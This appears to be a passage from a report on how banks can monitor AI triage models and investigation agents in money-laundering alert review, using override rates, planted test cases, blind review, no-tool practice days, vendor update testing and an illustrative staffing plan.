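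### What a falling override rate means

Suppose reviewers used to reject 8% of an agent's recommendations and now reject 5%. The agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have become less careful. The override rate, O, depends on both:

O = e·c + (1 − e)·f,

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, and f is the share of right ones that they reject. In the following invented example, f is always 2%.

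| | Wrong recommendations (e) | Share of these rejected (c) | Override rate (O) | Errors missed per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 60% | 7.8% | 40 |
| Better agent | 5% | 60% | 4.9% | 20 |
| Less careful reviewers | 10% | 31% | 4.9% | 69 |

A better agent and less careful reviewers both lower the override rate to 4.9%. But the number of missed errors halves with the better agent and rises by more than 70% with the less careful reviewers.

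The bank can tell the two apart by planting test cases, which measure c directly. If it plants 100 suspicious alerts that the agent appears to recommend closing, the reviewers should catch about 60 if they are as careful as before and only about 31 if they aren't. The bank can measure f in the same way by planting harmless alerts with correct recommendations. Measuring f matters because the override rate can also fall if reviewers stop rejecting good advice, which would be an improvement.

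Once the bank knows c and f, it can estimate the agent's error rate from the override rate on ordinary alerts:

e = (O − f) ÷ (c − f).

With an override rate of 4.9% and a catch rate of 60%, this gives an estimated error rate of 5% for the agent. The estimate will be too low if planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 45% of real ones, the agent's true error rate is nearly 7%.

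### Deciding before seeing the score

In blind review, the software hides the score and the agent's recommendation until the analyst has recorded her own decision. She can then see them and change her decision, and the bank keeps both answers. As in the experiment with fictitious patients, comparing her two answers shows how she responds to advice, at least on cases where the bank knows or later learns the truth. Blind decisions also give the bank some labels for retraining that the model hasn't influenced.

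Blind review gives up the time that the agent would have saved on those alerts. If an unaided review takes 20 minutes and an assisted one takes 10, blind review of 5% of alerts adds about 5% to the team's review time. The bank also has to keep the queue from revealing the agent's scores. If low-scoring alerts never reach analysts, or the riskiest always come first, an analyst can guess an alert's score from where it appears. Mixing some shelved alerts into the queue would help.

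It is unclear whether any bank has tested blind review on compliance alerts. Trying it would take little work, since the bank only has to change the order in which its software displays information.

### Working without the tool

Pilots sometimes switch off the autopilot and fly by hand to stay in practice. Analysts could similarly spend one day a month investigating alerts without scores or an agent. In a month of 20 working days, this would reduce output by 2.5% if the agent normally halves the time per alert, or by 4.5% if it cuts the time by 90%. The loss can't exceed 5%, which is one full day's output.

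The day should include difficult judgements as well as routine searches, because pilots lost more of their judgement than of their manual skill. An analyst who spent it closing simple cash alerts would get little practice at deciding whether a complicated explanation made sense.

In *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI*, Athow (2025) interviewed two of the researchers who studied AccComp. One of them, Joona Ruissalo, recommends training environments without automation and regular workshops in which employees solve unusual cases together. Workshops would suit schemes that each analyst rarely sees, such as laundering through false trade invoices. He also suggests audits in which employees must justify the system's outputs. These suggestions are expert advice rather than tested results.

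AccComp's experience suggests that practising early is easier than relearning later, since its accountants were still rebuilding their skills about two years after they lost the software. Regular days without the tool would also show managers what would happen if it failed. Managers would learn more from checking the quality of the decisions made on those days than from counting them.

### Screens that make people think first

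Working some days without the tool does not change an analyst's habits for the rest of the month. A bank could also design the tool so that she thinks more while using it.

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested one such design. They asked 704 British adults to practise ten fraction problems and then solve six without help. One group practised alone, and the other four had a language-model assistant that offered guidance and gave a complete answer only when explicitly asked.

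Two of the groups with the assistant received metacognitive feedback, a short message after each problem that described what help the person had requested, what this meant for their practice and what to watch for in the next problem. The messages didn't include advice to use the assistant less. Two groups, one of which also received the feedback, earned points for effort: ten for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance, five after asking for an intermediate result and one after asking for the complete answer.

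People who received feedback asked for the complete answer on about 12% of the problems, compared with 16% of those who had the assistant but no feedback. They then solved roughly 65% of the final problems, compared with 60%. The odds of solving a problem were 1.51 times as high with feedback, but the 95% interval runs from 0.98 to 2.33. Both results were significant on one-sided tests planned in advance (p = 0.026 for asking and 0.030 for solving). The more usual two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.06, so the evidence is promising but needs replication.

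The feedback seemed to work by interrupting a habit. People who had just asked for a complete answer asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it. An analyst's screen could similarly show that she has confirmed the last 12 closures without opening a source record.

The points had no such benefit. People who could earn them used the assistant less but did no better on the final problems, and they reported more mental effort than people who received feedback. The points weren't worth money, so a cash bonus might work differently. Still, the result gives banks little reason to reward analysts just for avoiding the agent.

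Access to the assistant did no clear harm in this experiment. People who had it without feedback or effort-based points solved 62% of the final problems, compared with 65% of those who had practised alone, and the difference wasn't significant. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to request a complete answer discouraged people from relying on the assistant, and fewer than 40% of this group ever asked for one. Investigation agents, by contrast, generally start with a finished conclusion. A bank could show the analyst the evidence first and the recommendation only after she clicked a button, but she would lose some of the time the agent saves.

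People took the final test minutes after practising, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts. No one had to catch a wrong answer either, which is the main job of an analyst supervising an agent. The feedback only brought people's results close to those of people who had never had the assistant.

Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people stop and think before they can accept an answer. Blind review is one example. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that in research at Harvard these designs most helped people who were already inclined to think hard. If that holds for analysts, the ones most likely to click "confirm" would benefit least. Maier and colleagues found no such difference with their feedback, so the two approaches may suit different people.

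### Training juniors who never see easy alerts

A bank that shelves its simple alerts can train new analysts on the old ones it has on file. A recruit could decide alone what to do with each of 300 alerts and then see what a panel of experts had decided. At 20 minutes per alert, this would take 100 hours. Three experts reviewing every alert at the same pace would need another 300 hours between them, but the bank could reuse their answers for later recruits.

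Unlike ordinary alert review, this would give recruits regular feedback. The bank could also include a higher proportion of suspicious alerts than an ordinary queue contains, which helped trainees in the 2012 security experiment. But recruits should see a more realistic mixture before they start work, or they may expect to find crime too often.

The bank could also let juniors review the sampled shelved alerts. They would see real, current customers, and the bank needs someone to do the work anyway. But a junior will miss more suspicious alerts than an experienced analyst, so the bank would underestimate how many the model misses. A senior colleague could review the same alerts separately, which would double the work but give the two of them something specific to discuss.

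There is again more evidence from airports than from banks. Buser and colleagues cite several studies in which training improved screeners' ability to find threats. For alerts, training on old cases is still a sensible recommendation, but someone should test it against ordinary training.

### Testing a vendor's model and stopping it

A bank that buys its triage model usually can't inspect how it works, but it can keep a private set of old alerts and run them through every new version. Suppose the set contains 500 alerts that led to reports, and the old version kept 450 of them while the new one keeps 455. The new version could still have dropped 20 alerts that the old one kept, while adding 25 others. If most of those 20 involve one scheme, the bank has a new gap in detecting that scheme. Someone has to read the 20 alerts to find out, so the bank needs an investigator for this as well as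 a data scientist.

The Dutch Banking Association also recommends tracking whether the distribution of scores has changed, for example with the population stability index. The bank needs only the scores for this, so it can do it even if the vendor keeps the model secret. A large change is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since customers may have changed their habits.

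Banks that build their own systems can correct more of the faults they find. In the HKMA's case study of Bank C, the first version of the software that checks applicants' pictures was 65 to 70% accurate. Staff studied its failures and labelled the suspicious part of each picture, which helped the software learn considerably better. A bank that buys software may have to ask the vendor to make such corrections, so its contract should give it the right to test updates, refuse them and go back to an earlier version.

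Finding a fault achieves little if nobody can stop the system. In the 10,000-alert example, switching off suppression would more than quadruple the analysts' queue, so few managers would order it lightly. A bank needs smaller steps it can take first, such as lowering the threshold, or sending every alert about one type of customer to an analyst until the vendor fixes the fault. It should also decide in advance who can order these steps, and that person shouldn't need permission from whoever controls the staffing budget.

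The sources discussed here include no controlled test of this safeguard, but Starling's experience supports it, because staff there quickly found the screening fault once they finally looked.

### An illustrative monitoring plan

The following plan is an illustration, not a tested standard. It assumes a bank receives 10,000 alerts a month, in the same proportions as in the earlier example, and uses an agent to draft recommendations on the alerts the model doesn't shelve. The bank has 14 analysts, who each review about 2,000 alerts a year and spend the rest of their time on cases. A review takes 20 minutes unaided and 10 minutes assisted.

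| Activity | Amount per year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random reviews of shelved alerts | 3,660 (915 a quarter) | 1,220 |
| Reviews just below the threshold | 600 | 200 |
| Planted cases among the sampled shelved alerts | 120 | 40 |
| Planted cases in the main queue | 560 (40 per analyst) | 93 |
| Half a day a month without scores or the agent | About 1,760 alerts | 294 |
| Training two recruits on old alerts | 600 alerts, plus 40 hours of mentoring | 240 |
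| Three experts agreeing on answers | 430 cases in the first year | 430 |
| Testing the vendor's systems | Every update | 400 |
| Total | | About 2,900 |

This is nearly two full-time jobs, or a little under a tenth of the 30,600 hours a year the bank saves by shelving alerts.

The Dutch Banking Association says a monitoring plan should name who is responsible and set the dates, methods and sample sizes in advance. It should also schedule times for users to report results that seem wrong. Here the head of investigations would own the plan and hold a meeting each quarter at which analysts could challenge the model's decisions. The bank would also agree beforehand on what to do about bad results:

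- **Shelved alerts.** If reviewers recognise half of the suspicious alerts, they should find about three a quarter. Seven or more would happen by chance only about once in 30 quarters, so the bank would lower the threshold while it investigated. If they found none, it would check how many of the planted cases they had caught before concluding that the model had improved.
- **Wrong recommendations.** Half of the planted cases in the main queue are suspicious alerts that the agent appears to recommend closing, which makes 70 a quarter for the whole team. If analysts normally catch 60% of these and the figure falls below half, the bank would first look at their workload and how long they spend on each alert. It would consider retraining only if they had enough time.
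- **Unaided skill.** On the half-days without the agent, analysts record their decisions before seeing its recommendations, so these sessions also serve as blind review. In one session a year, everyone judges the same ten cases with answers from the expert panel. If the team's results fell two years in a row, the bank would double the time analysts spend without the agent.
- **Vendor updates.** If a new version shelved several alerts of the same type that the old version had kept, the tester could refuse the update without asking anyone else.

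The bank should also run the ten-case test once before it introduces the agent. A smaller bank couldn't afford the whole plan. It could begin with the planted cases and half-days, which take little of analysts' time, and share the cost of the expert panel with other banks. But its sample of shelved alerts would have to be nearly as large, because the number of reviews needed depends on how rare suspicious alerts are and very little on the bank's size.
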